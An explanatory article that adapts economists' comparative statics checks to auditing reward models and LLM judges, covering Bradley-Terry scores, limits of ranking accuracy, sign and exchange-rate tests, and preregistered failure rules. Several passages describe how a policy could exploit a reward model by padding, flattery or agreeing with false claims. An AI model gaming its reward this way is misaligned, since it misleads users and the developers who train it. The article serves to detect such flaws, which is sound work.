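# Comparative statics checks for reward and preference models

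## What reward models do and what comparative statics asks of them

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to represent how good a person would find the answer. Developers use these scores to train language models, choose among answers and compare finished systems, because people cannot judge all the text this work produces. A comparative statics check tests whether the score changes as it should when one thing about the answer changes. For instance, the auditor adds a factual error or a paragraph of padding, scores both versions, and looks at the direction and size of the difference. The term comes from economics, where it means comparing outcomes before and after an outside condition changes.

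### From pairs of answers to a score

People find it hard to put a number on a paragraph of text, but they can usually say which of two paragraphs is better, so reward models are trained on comparisons. A developer collects prompts, obtains two answers to each, and asks a person (or another AI system) to mark one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The developer then adds a small output layer to an existing language model, which converts the model's internal representation of the whole text into one score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the most common design.

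A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the human choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The win probability, meaning the probability that a judge prefers A to B, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, and leads of 1, 2 and 3 points give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Economists know the same formula as the binary logit model of choice, as Rawat points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). This shared origin is part of the reason their ways of checking a model are useful here.

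Training adjusts the reward model until its win probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is about 2.13, and the training step pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss has no term for truth, clarity or length. If the chosen answers in the data are longer than the rejected ones, a score that rises with length will lower the loss, even if nobody chose an answer for its length.

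### Where the scores go

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to its starting point, because a policy that drifts far enough can produce text that scores well but reads badly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, relies on a single reward model in its RLHF stage. It takes prompts from a public dataset but ignores the dataset's human preference labels. Instead, an off-the-shelf reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, supplies every reward, and the developers add a penalty that grows with length.

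RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of a good answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Reward models matter most for tasks whose results a program can't check.

Reward models are also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also filter training data by keeping the texts that score well. Researchers use reward models in evaluation as a substitute for human raters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward against which they measured other reward models.

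Evaluation often uses an LLM judge instead, which is a language model given written instructions to rate answers or pick the better of two. The term "preference model" will cover both reward models and LLM judges. A widely copied judge prompt, which Lambert reproduces, includes an instruction not to let the length of an answer influence the verdict. An auditor can test whether verdicts actually stay the same when an answer gets longer.

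### Only differences carry meaning

Adding the same constant c to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the difference between any two scores unchanged, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). The win probabilities and the training loss therefore stay the same. For example, scores of 4 and 2 give the same win probability as scores of 104 and 102. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each training pair compares answers to the same prompt. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

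Rawat gives a small example in which an engine has low or high mileage and its owner keeps or replaces it. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. He works backwards from the ideal policy and recovers 0.24 and −1.26. Both are too low by 0.76, so the gap between them is still exactly 1.5. At high mileage, the recovered rewards are off by a different amount, but the gap between them is again correct.

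The rule holds only for decisions within a prompt, but data filtering often compares answers to different prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used each of six open reward models to score a pool of human-rated answers to 378 prompts, and kept the top 30 percent. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of a separate set of answers to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell most for the reward model that *Rufus-Air* used. So the level of the scores on a prompt can hold useful information about quality, even though the standard loss doesn't fix that level.

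In a comparative statics check, the auditor scores an answer to the same prompt before and after an edit. The reward change is the second score minus the first, so any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels.

The size of a reward change is harder to interpret. A single comparison records which answer won, but not by how much. The margin comes from the formula, which converts a 73 percent preference into a reward gap of 1 and an 88 percent preference into a gap of 2. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if people only ever reveal comparisons, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. An auditor can accept that and still use sizes by converting them into the win probabilities that the reward model implies, which can at least be compared with how often people actually prefer one version to the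 other.

### What ranking accuracy leaves out

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model gives the higher score to the answer already known to be the better of two. The benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by setting one correct answer against three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time instead of 50. Its 1,865 prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

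Accuracy of this kind depends only on the sign of each score difference, so it can hide differences between models. In an invented example, two reward models both give 3 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Model 1 then subtracts 0.01 points per word, and Model 2 adds 0.01. The test set has three pairs.

| Pair | Answer | Words | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
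| 1 | wrong | 120 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | correct | 150 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | wrong | 90 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | correct | 80 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 3 | wrong | 80 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Both models rank every pair correctly, for an accuracy of 100 percent. Adding 100 words of empty repetition to the correct answer in pair 1 lowers its score from 2.0 to 1.0 under Model 1, but raises it from 4.0 to 5.0 under Model 2. The increase implies that a judge would prefer the padded version 73 percent of the time. Under Model 2, the wrong answer in pair 1 would also overtake the correct one with a little over 280 extra words. Training a policy on Model 2 would therefore reward padding. The benchmark did not reveal this problem because no wrong answer in the test set was padded enough to outscore the correct one.

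Accuracy would catch this fault if the test set included pairs of padded and unpadded answers, and a check on the direction of a reward change is a kind of accuracy test on specially made pairs. Ordinary benchmark pairs differ in many ways at once, so an auditor cannot tell from a correct ranking which difference produced it, whereas an edited pair is built to differ in one way. The size of the change also matters, and counting correct signs leaves it out. Benchmarks have begun to account for size to some extent. One part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and gives credit when the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

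Razin and colleagues found direct evidence that training depends on the size of reward differences as well as their order. They took their "true" reward and squeezed its scores together while keeping their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy but very small differences between scores. They trained one copy of a language model on it and other copies on five ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. The experiment ran for only six passes over the data, and its "true" reward was itself a reward model, so it provides little evidence about long training runs, in which less accurate rewards tend to do damage.

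Accuracy still has some value. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark results and performance in best-of-16 selection. The relation was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The benchmark could identify weak reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similar policies, and some top scorers did badly when they came from a different model family than the policy. Earlier, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported only a weak positive relation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative one among the top models on the original RewardBench.

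### Comparative statics in economics

Economic models can also fit past data well and still give absurd predictions when something changes. Comparative statics is the standard way economists work out what a model predicts after a change. A textbook from DePauw University describes it in four steps: solve the model, change one outside condition while holding all others fixed, solve it again, and compare the two solutions.

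In a market where buyers want 100 − P units at price P and sellers offer P units, supply equals demand at a price of 50. If a rise in incomes lifts demand to 120 − P, the equilibrium price rises to 60. The comparative static result is that 20 extra units of demand raise the price by 10. It compares the two equilibria but does not describe the path between them or how long the adjustment takes. Often the economist cannot defend an exact figure and gives only the direction; Watkins, of San José State University, calls the sign of the change a crucial bit of information. Sign checks and elasticities, which measure proportional changes, carry over most readily to reward models.

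### Three questions under one name

Applied to reward models, the phrase can refer to three separate questions.

**How does the score change when the answer changes?** The auditor edits the answer while keeping the reward model and the prompt fixed. This means evaluating one fixed function at two points, with nothing to solve for as there is in the market example. It is closer to using an estimated demand function to predict the quantity at a higher price. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) does this kind of check, looking for edits that preserve an answer's meaning but reverse which of two answers scores higher. *DynaCF* (2026) works on the same relation between text and score, and aims to weaken a reward model's reliance on shortcuts.

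Studying how learned scores respond to changes in the training comparisons is comparative statics in the economist's full sense, since the scores are the solution to a fitting problem and the comparisons are the outside condition. Counterintuitively, adding a comparison that favours an answer can lower that answer's score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) gives an example in which a single parameter determines all scores. Answer A's score equals the parameter, and answer B's score is twice the parameter. A new comparison that favours A over B lowers the parameter, because that is the only way to improve A relative to B. A's score therefore falls, although B's falls by twice as much. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) observed the same effect in six Llama language models, where a training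 step on a pair sometimes lowered the preferred answer's score. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, adding a comparison with a very small weight in the fit never narrows the preferred answer's lead.

**How does the trained policy change when the reward changes?** Here the policy is the solution and the reward is the outside condition. Developers usually care about this change ultimately, and it depends on the language model being trained as well as the reward model. Razin and colleagues found that the reward model that worked best for one language model was not the best for another.

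Most existing probes measure how an edit changes the score, largely because this takes little compute. Testing an edit requires two scores and no training, so an auditor can run thousands of edits on a reward model that someone else built. Questions about the policy require a training run for every reward under study. Even Malik and colleagues, who tested 113 reward models by best-of-n selection, ran reinforcement learning with only 17.

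## How economists check demand models, and which checks carry over

A demand model predicts how much of each product people will buy at given prices. Economists estimate it from past sales or surveys and use it to predict sales at prices nobody has charged yet, for instance after a merger or a new tax. To check the model, they change a price in it and see how predicted demand changes. Some of these checks carry over to reward models almost unchanged. A reward model will pass others no matter what it has learned, so passing them is no evidence of quality.

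### What a believable demand model should do

If the price of a product rises and nothing else changes, people should buy less of it. Economists call this the law of demand. They measure the effect with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity for a 1 percent change in price. An own-price elasticity of −2 means a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by 2 percent. A cross-price elasticity measures how one product's price affects the sales of another. For substitutes, such as two brands of washing powder, it should be positive, because when one brand's price rises, some of its buyers switch to the other.

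The size of an elasticity has to be plausible too. An own-price elasticity of −40 would mean that a 1 percent price rise cuts a brand's sales by 40 percent, and most analysts would doubt the model. A value of −0.3 is suspiciously small if the seller is free to set its price. The seller could earn a higher profit by charging more, since it would lose few customers, and it is odd that it hasn't already done so.

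The Slutsky condition is a stricter test. A price rise makes a product dearer relative to everything else, and it also makes the product's buyers poorer. Suppose someone gives the buyers just enough extra income to afford what they bought before. Economists call what they then buy compensated demand, and it should not go up when the price does. Bhattacharya (2020), in *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models*, gives the textbook version for a single product:

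∂q/∂p + q · ∂q/∂y ≤ 0,

where q is the quantity, p the price and y the buyer's income. The first term is the ordinary price effect. The second is the effect of the compensation, since someone who buys q units needs q extra dollars to make up for a one-dollar price rise. Take a household that buys 10 units, cuts back by 2 after a one-dollar rise, and buys 0.1 more units for each extra dollar of income. Its compensated change is −2 + 10 × 0.1 = −1, so it passes. If each extra dollar led it to buy 0.3 more units, the sum would be +1, and no consumer with consistent preferences would behave that way.

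With several products, theory also requires the compensated effects to be symmetric. A compensated one-dollar rise in the price of tea must change coffee purchases by as much as the same rise in the price of coffee changes tea purchases. Economists don't always treat such requirements as certain. Bakhitov (2020), in *Frequentist Shrinkage Under Inequality Constraints*, averages an unrestricted estimate with one constrained to fit the theory, and gives the unrestricted estimate more weight the further apart the two are.

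The conditions differ when people buy either one unit or nothing, which is closer to a rater choosing one of two answers. Bhattacharya proves that two conditions then matter. The probability of buying must not rise with the price, and it must not rise when price and income go up by the same amount. After such an increase, a buyer has the same money left as before but a non-buyer is richer, so not buying becomes more attractive.

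### How a formula can dictate the answer

The simplest widely used demand model is the logit. It gives every product a utility, which falls by α for each extra dollar of price, and it converts utilities into market shares with the same exponential formula that turns reward scores into win probabilities. A one-dollar price rise lowers a product's share s by αs(1 − s). Multiplying by p/s turns this into a proportional change, which gives

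own-price elasticity = −αp(1 − s).

Suppose α is 0.5 and two brands each have 10 percent of the market. The brand that costs $4 has an elasticity of −1.8, and the one that costs $8 has an elasticity of −3.6. Under the standard rule for a profit-maximising seller of one product, the profit margin as a fraction of the price is 1 divided by the size of the elasticity. The model therefore implies a margin of 56 percent on the cheaper brand and 28 percent on the more expensive one. α is the only number in this comparison estimated from sales data, and the pattern comes from the analyst's choice of formula. *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* (Nevo, 2000) points out that a model using the logarithm of price would give both brands roughly the same elasticity.

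The formula also gives the elasticity of a brand's share with respect to the price of another product k. It is αp(k)s(k), where p(k) and s(k) are the price and share of product k. This is positive whenever α is positive, so a logit with a sensible price coefficient always passes the cross-price check, but its predictions can still be badly wrong. Nevo's example is a price rise for Lucky Charms, a children's cereal. If Cap'n Crunch and Grape Nuts have equal market shares, the logit predicts that equal numbers of customers will switch to each, even though Cap'n Crunch is another children's cereal and Grape Nuts is a plain one.

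The usual remedy is a mixed logit, in which consumers differ in how much they care about price and other characteristics. It makes switching between similar products more realistic, and Nevo also expected it to free own-price elasticities from the formula. *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models* (Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) shows that it often doesn't. In the common versions, a product's own-price elasticity is still close to a fixed quadratic function of its price. A model avoids this only if price sensitivity is correlated with tastes for other characteristics. Of 25 recent papers in leading economics journals, only one estimated such a correlation directly, and another seven introduced one indirectly through demographic data.

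Goldszmidt and colleagues then used an experiment in which a large American retailer set toothpaste prices at random in more than 4,000 stores. They estimated average price effects with methods that assume much less about the shape of demand than mixed logits do. The mixed logits could not reproduce these estimates, even with correlated tastes. Because the prices were random, the mismatch cannot come from sellers charging more for better products, which is the usual suspicion. The likely cause is therefore the mixed logit formula.

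### Models that predict choices well and react badly

More flexible demand models don't guarantee the signs of cross-price elasticities. In *Anomalies in Estimates of Cross-Price Elasticities for Marketing Mix Models*, Bonfrer, Berndt and Silk (2006) fitted two such models to sales of 127 brands at a supermarket chain. They sorted the brands into 25 narrow groups within which every brand should be a substitute for every other. Of the 732 cross-price elasticities, 17 to 18 percent were negative, depending on the model. In more than 40 percent of brand pairs, the two elasticities had opposite signs, so that raising A's price increased B's sales but raising B's price reduced A's. Only seven groups had no negative estimates.

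Bonfrer and colleagues argue that some negative signs may be correct. A price cut on one brand leaves shoppers with more to spend, and if they spend enough of it on a rival brand, the rival's sales rise too. The predictions they derived from this argument held in some statistical tests and failed in others, and no variable consistently explained the pairs with opposite signs. In pairs where both estimates were negative, both were statistically significant less than 30 percent of the time, so noise probably accounts for a good part of the problem.

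Neural networks are a closer parallel to reward models. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, used a survey in which about 2,000 people in Singapore chose between walking, public transport, ride sharing, driving and an autonomous vehicle. They trained the same network 100 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. On average, the networks predicted choices 5 to 8 percentage points more accurately than a logit, and they matched the overall shares of the five options much better. For driving, the networks predicted a share of 46.9 percent and the logit predicted 68.6 percent, while the true share was 44.5 percent.

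Wang and colleagues then varied the cost of driving and held everything else at its average. In one trained network, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 percent as the cost rose from $7 to $9. In another, people became much more likely to drive as the cost rose above $25, a range in which the survey had few observations. Yet the two networks predicted choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 60.2 and 58.6 percent. Across the 100 networks, the elasticity of driving with respect to its own cost averaged a reasonable −1.9, but its standard deviation was 5.0. Averaging the networks' predictions smoothed out most of the odd behaviour, but above $20 the averaged model still predicted that people would switch away from public transport as driving became more expensive.

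Later studies scored models on how often they obey the law of demand. Feng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for choice analysis*, raise the cost of an option slightly for each person in the data and count how often the predicted probability of choosing it falls. A logit with a negative cost coefficient scores 100 percent. Ordinary neural networks have no such guarantee, so Feng and colleagues added a training penalty for cost effects with the wrong sign. On travel surveys from Chicago and London, the penalty raised the score by around 6 percentage points, by about 20 when training data were scarce, and by about 65 for networks that had done badly on data unlike their training data. The networks kept their predictive power, which suggests that the data had left the signs of the cost effects largely undetermined.

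*Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty of this kind with a check after fitting. Its model is a logit in which neural networks adjust each traveller's sensitivity to times, fares and transfers. The penalty discourages positive effects but does not rule them out, so Yun and colleagues raised each of these attributes by one standard deviation in the fitted model and recorded the change in the probability of choosing that mode of travel. All 11 effects in data from Seoul and all 11 in data from London had the right sign. Accuracy would not have shown whether the signs were right, since in London the logit was right 74.0 percent of the time, the new model 74.2 percent, and a plain neural network with nothing to keep its signs correct 74.6 percent. One sign per attribute is still a coarse test, because the effect could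 be reversed for a minority of travellers.

### Counterparts for a reward model

A reward model, like the networks that Wang and colleagues tested, combines a neural network with a logit formula, in this case the two-option version called Bradley-Terry. The formula guarantees that a higher score means a higher win probability, but it does not constrain how the network's score depends on the text. The translation of the economic checks below is a proposal, and all its reward changes are invented.

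For a reward model, the own-price check becomes a test of whether the reward moves in the right direction, for instance whether it falls when the auditor adds an error to a response. Following Feng and colleagues, the auditor can repeat the test over many prompts and report how often the direction is right, because the average change can look sensible even when the reward moves the wrong way in a large minority of cases.

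The auditor can judge the size of a reward change by converting it into a change in win probability, which also depends on how far ahead the answer already was. The table shows the change in win probability when an edit adds 0.3 to an answer's score and a rival answer to the same prompt stays the same.

| Lead over the rival before the edit | Win probability before | Win probability after | Gain in percentage points |
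|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 15.4% | 3.5 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 57.4% | 7.4 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 90.9% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.7% | 0.5 |

The gains shrink at the bottom of the table for the same reason that the logit elasticity contains (1 − s). For a small change in reward, the win probability P moves by P(1 − P) times that change, whatever the text contains. The table is therefore not evidence that the reward model treats padding differently in strong answers. To test that, an auditor has to compare the reward changes. A good default is to compare each edited answer with its own original, so that the win probability always starts at 50 percent and a reward change of 0.3 always raises it to 57.4 percent.

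The cross-price check is uninformative for an ordinary reward model, because the model scores each answer separately and editing answer B cannot change answer A's score. Improving B does lower A's win probability, but the formula for win probability guarantees this. The check is informative for an LLM judge that reads several answers together. The auditor can make B worse, leave A unchanged, and see whether the judge's rating of A changes.

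The Slutsky condition tests whether choices could have come from one consistent set of preferences. That purpose carries over, but the condition itself has no direct counterpart, because an answer has no price and a rater spends no income. A reward model passes a consistency test by construction, since it scores every answer on a single scale and its rankings therefore can't form a cycle. An LLM judge that only compares pairs might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and an auditor can look for such cycles.

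### An exchange rate between attributes

Economists often want to know how much of one thing people would give up for another. Suppose that in a travel model, each extra minute lowers utility by 0.1 and each extra dollar spent lowers it by 0.5. The traveller's willingness to pay to save a minute is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 dollars, or $12 an hour.

Wang and colleagues compute the same quantity for neural networks, which have no single coefficient for time or money. They divide the effect of time on the probability of choosing an option by the effect of cost on that probability. In a logit, each effect equals s(1 − s) times the corresponding effect on utility, where s is the probability of choosing the option. That factor cancels, so the result equals the ratio of the utility effects.

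The same ratio can compare two attributes of an answer. Suppose that 100 words of padding add 0.3 to the score and one factual error subtracts 0.6. Each word is then worth 0.003, and the number of words n that offsets one error solves

0.003 × n = 0.6, so n = 200.

The exchange rate is 200 words per error. Under this reward model, a policy could offset the reward lost to a factual mistake by adding about two paragraphs of filler. Most readers will find that easier to judge than a reward change of −0.6. The ratio also stays the same if every score is multiplied by a constant, so we can use it to compare reward models whose scores have different spreads.

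The calculation assumes that the second 100 words add as much as the first. Extending a slope measured in one place is risky, as the sudden drops and reversals in the Singapore networks show. If the second 100 words added only 0.1, 200 words would offset 0.4 of the 0.6, and further padding might never make up the rest. The auditor can avoid the assumption by adding words to the faulty answer until its score matches the original, then reporting how many words that took or that no tested length was enough.

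The ratio also becomes unstable when padding has almost no effect. If 100 words add 0.01, the exchange rate is 6,000 words, and a little noise could double it or make it negative. A negative value means padding lowers the score, so no trade exists. An auditor should always report the two reward changes alongside their ratio.

Judging whether an exchange rate is acceptable requires outside evidence. A transport economist, for example, can compare an estimated value of time with local wages. It is hard to argue that any amount of padding makes up for an error. But people may well accept a small mistake in a much fuller answer, and only their choices can show how much useful detail that takes.

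### What pairwise comparisons cannot identify

The logit formula also makes the strong assumption that the ratio between the probabilities of any two options stays the same, whatever else is available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is why the formula predicts that Lucky Charms loses customers equally to two very different cereals.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a classic example about buses. Half of all riders prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer red buses from company A to red buses from company B. When riders can choose among all three, the logit predicts that a third will take each bus. It therefore predicts that two thirds will take a red bus, although only half of all riders prefer red to blue.

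The same thing can happen with answers. Suppose two formal answers are almost identical, a third is casual, and raters are evenly split between the two styles. Each answer beats each of the others half the time, so a reward model gives all three the same score, and the formula predicts that each would win a three-way choice a third of the time. But the casual answer would actually win about half the time, and the two formal answers would split the other half.

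More pairwise comparisons would not help. If the raters had unrelated tastes for the three answers, every pair would still come out at 50 percent, but each answer really would win a third of the three-way choices. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove this more generally for a model in which utilities are normally distributed and can be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many patterns of taste produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. They also prove that best-of-three choices are enough to tell these patterns apart.

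A check that compares an edited answer with its original involves only two options, so this assumption doesn't distort it. The limitation matters when someone draws further conclusions from the score. A reward change of zero might mean that raters barely noticed an edit, or that half of them liked it and half hated it. Developers who use scores to predict which of several answers most people would pick face the same problem, especially if many candidates are near copies of one another.

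### Where the analogy weakens

Demand theory predicts the sign of a price effect because it assumes that people like having more money left over. There is no comparable assumption for the attributes of a text. Extra length helps when an answer has skipped a step and hurts when the reader wanted one line. Hedging is right for an uncertain forecast but irritating in the answer to a multiplication problem. A false statement belongs in an answer if the user asked for a list of common misconceptions. The auditor therefore has to choose the expected sign for a particular kind of prompt and defend that choice, and a failed check may show that the expectation was wrong. Bonfrer and colleagues made the same argument about negative cross-price effects, where the theory was much stronger.

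In another respect, the auditor of a reward model has an easier job than the economist. Nevo says the ideal way to learn about price effects is to offer different consumers random prices and watch what they buy. Economists can seldom do this. Firms charge more for products they know are better, and researchers can't observe everything the firms know, so expensive products can seem to sell well despite their price. Much of the work in demand estimation goes into finding price changes unrelated to quality. Rawat contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where researchers can usually generate any variation they want. Auditors can do the same because they can score any text.

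However, the edits themselves reintroduce confounding. Setting a price to $5 changes only the price, but adding a compliment to an answer also makes it longer and may change its tone. Length then confounds the comparison, as quality did when the economist could not observe it.

An auditor may also be unsure what to hold fixed. Yun and colleagues simulated licence holders aged 50 or over in Seoul giving up their driving licences. When they changed only the licence, as in an ordinary logit, the subway's share fell by 0.23 percentage points. When they used their own model, which also let car ownership fall because people without a licence seldom keep a car, the subway's share rose by 0.53 points. Similarly, an auditor who puts a wrong number in the middle of a calculation must decide whether to recompute the later steps from it or leave them unchanged. The two edits can change the reward differently.

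An auditor who can score any text can also easily write answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the model may behave as erratically on them as the Singapore networks did above $25. A failure on such answers might involve text that no policy would ever produce, or exactly the kind of text that a policy produces when it is optimised for high scores. The auditor should therefore record how unusual the edited answers are and keep the failures.

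Finally, querying a reward model shows what the model has learned, not what people want. Goldszmidt and colleagues could compare their models with real shoppers' behaviour under random prices. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is to compare the win probability it implies with raters' choices. If the reward change implies that 57.4 percent of people prefer the padded version but only 30 percent of raters choose it, the reward model is wrong about padding.

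## Stating the expected change and the rule for failure

An auditor who looks at the scores first can find a reason for almost any reward change. If a longer answer gains 0.4 points, the auditor can say that readers probably like detail, and if it loses 0.4, that they probably like brevity. A check can fail only if the auditor has written down beforehand which results count as failure.

### What the auditor fixes before scoring

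The auditor records the exact version of the reward model and the template that joins the prompt to the answer, chooses the prompts and original answers, and writes the instructions for the edit. The auditor also needs a rule for discarding botched edits, such as one that was meant to insert a wrong figure but inserted a correct one, and should apply it before seeing any scores. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to look hardest for faults in the edits that gave unwelcome results.

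To define success, the tester still has to choose the expected sign, the kinds of prompt it covers, the tolerance band and the number of pairs. An invented example might read: "For factual questions with one correct answer, replacing the correct figure with a wrong one should lower the reward in at least 95 percent of 400 pairs, and the faulty version's win probability against the original should average no more than 20 percent." Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win probability of 20 percent corresponds to a reward change of about −1.4. Anyone who thinks 95 percent too lenient or 20 percent too strict can object before the results are in.

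When the expected change is zero, the check also needs a tolerance band, because a neural network almost never gives two different texts exactly the same score. If the auditor treats any preference probability between 47 and 53 percent as a toss-up, the band for the reward change runs from about −0.12 to 0.12.

### Where the expected signs come from

The table gives reasonable defaults for common edits. Some expectations follow from logic or checkable facts. Others depend on what readers find useful or on an adopted principle about how an assistant should behave.

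| Edit to the answer | Expected sign | Scope | Source of the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a correct fact or figure with a wrong one | Down | Prompts that ask for true statements, so not fiction or lists of misconceptions | Ground truth |
| Break a step in a proof or calculation | Down | Tasks where the reader relies on the reasoning | Logic |
| Swap ordinary words for close synonyms | Not at all | General prose, but not code, quotations or legal terms | Logic, if the meaning really is the same |
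| Repeat a point the answer has already made | Down or not at all | Prompts that do not ask for a summary | Human judgement |
| Add a missing step | Up | Answers that a reader could not follow without it | Human judgement |
| Turn a paragraph into a list | Up for instructions, down for a letter of condolence | Set separately for each kind of prompt | Human judgement |
| Add a compliment to the user | Down or not at all | All prompts except requests for encouragement | Stated principle |
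| Agree with a user's false claim | Down | Claims that evidence can settle | Ground truth and stated principle |
| Remove a justified expression of doubt | Down | Questions that the evidence leaves open | Stated principle |

When the expected sign rests on human judgement, it is a prediction about readers, so the auditor should support it with a human reference rate, the share of people who prefer the edited answer to the original. When it rests on a principle, the auditor should report the source, which might be a developer's published guidelines or the auditor's own view.

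People sometimes prefer the flawed answer. Suppose that 60 percent of raters choose the version with a compliment in it, and that the compliment raises the reward by 0.4, which implies a win probability of 60 percent. The reward model has learned the raters' preference accurately, but it still fails a check based on the principle that flattery should not raise the reward. The auditor should report both facts, because the remedy depends on whether the model matches the raters. If the reward model implied 80 percent, it would overstate the raters' preference, and a better fit to the same comparisons would help. At 60 percent the fit is already good, and more comparisons from the same raters would only teach the model the same preference.

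What should set the expectation depends on the attribute. For factual errors, such as a wrong date, the facts set it, even if most raters prefer the faulty answer. That preference is still worth knowing about, since it may mean that the raters couldn't check the date. For whether a recipe reads better as a list, readers' preferences set the expectation, and an auditor who overrules them is imposing a personal taste. Flattery is harder because the principle against it is meant to override what people enjoy in the moment. The auditor can't settle the expectation here by measurement and has to say whose principle it is.

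A reward model that disagrees with human raters is not always wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Its training data included 160,800 pairs of conversations that people had labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. After training, the model still scored the rejected conversation higher in 26 percent of these pairs. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label every text as helpful or not and harmless or not. Where these labels favoured one side of a pair, they matched the human choice in 86 percent of the pairs that the reward model had ranked as people did both before and after training, but in only 34 percent of the pairs it had ranked against people both times.

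The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo often agreed with each other but not with the human raters. Some of those human labels are probably close to random, since GPT-4 Turbo rated 73 percent of all pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness, and manual checks found many pairs indistinguishable. But two language models can also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text. Their agreement is a good reason to have new raters label those pairs, but not to overrule the original raters.

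### Finding attributes worth testing

The table covers the obvious attributes. A reward model may also respond to attributes nobody has listed, and researchers have developed several ways to look for them.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, start from a prompt and two scored answers and look for edits that reverse the ranking. For each of 15 attributes, including correctness, assertiveness, verbosity and harmlessness, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words, then rewrites the higher-scored answer to make it worse in that respect or the lower-scored answer to make it better. The reward model scores each rewrite against the other, unedited answer. The method groups the rewrites by whether they reversed the ranking and, over many comparisons, gives a flip rate for each attribute.

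On two datasets with short answers, Jiang and colleagues found at least one edit that reversed the ranking for each of the two answers in 69 and 80 percent of comparisons, compared with 22 and 21 percent for random rewrites by the same language model. On a third dataset, with much longer answers, the figures were 33 percent for the edits and 4 percent for random rewrites. In one example, the prompt was about betting on dog fights, and the better answer declined to help. Rewriting that answer to be disrespectful to the user raised its score, and so did adding incorrect information. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, also favored disrespectful rewrites.

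A flip rate is a poor measure of how much an edit changes the reward, though. If one answer leads by 4 points, lowering its score by 3 doesn't reverse the ranking, but if it leads by only 0.05, lowering its score by 0.1 does. The edits that don't reverse the ranking also include some that moved the score the wrong way, as the disrespectful rewrites did, and Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation. An auditor can use flips to pick attributes, but should test them using the reward changes.

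A fixed list also can't reveal anything that isn't on it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write its own explanations. The model takes a prompt and two answers, with the higher-scored one marked, and writes short descriptions of behaviours that might explain the difference in score, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." To test each description, a second language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower the score. The results are used to train the first model to prefer descriptions that passed both halves of the test to those that didn't.

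Between 38 and 48 percent of the trained explainers' descriptions passed in both directions on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Before this training, 25 to 40 percent passed, and about 20 percent passed for attributes picked from the fixed list of Jiang and colleagues. Even the best explainer was therefore wrong more often than right, so its descriptions are only candidate explanations.

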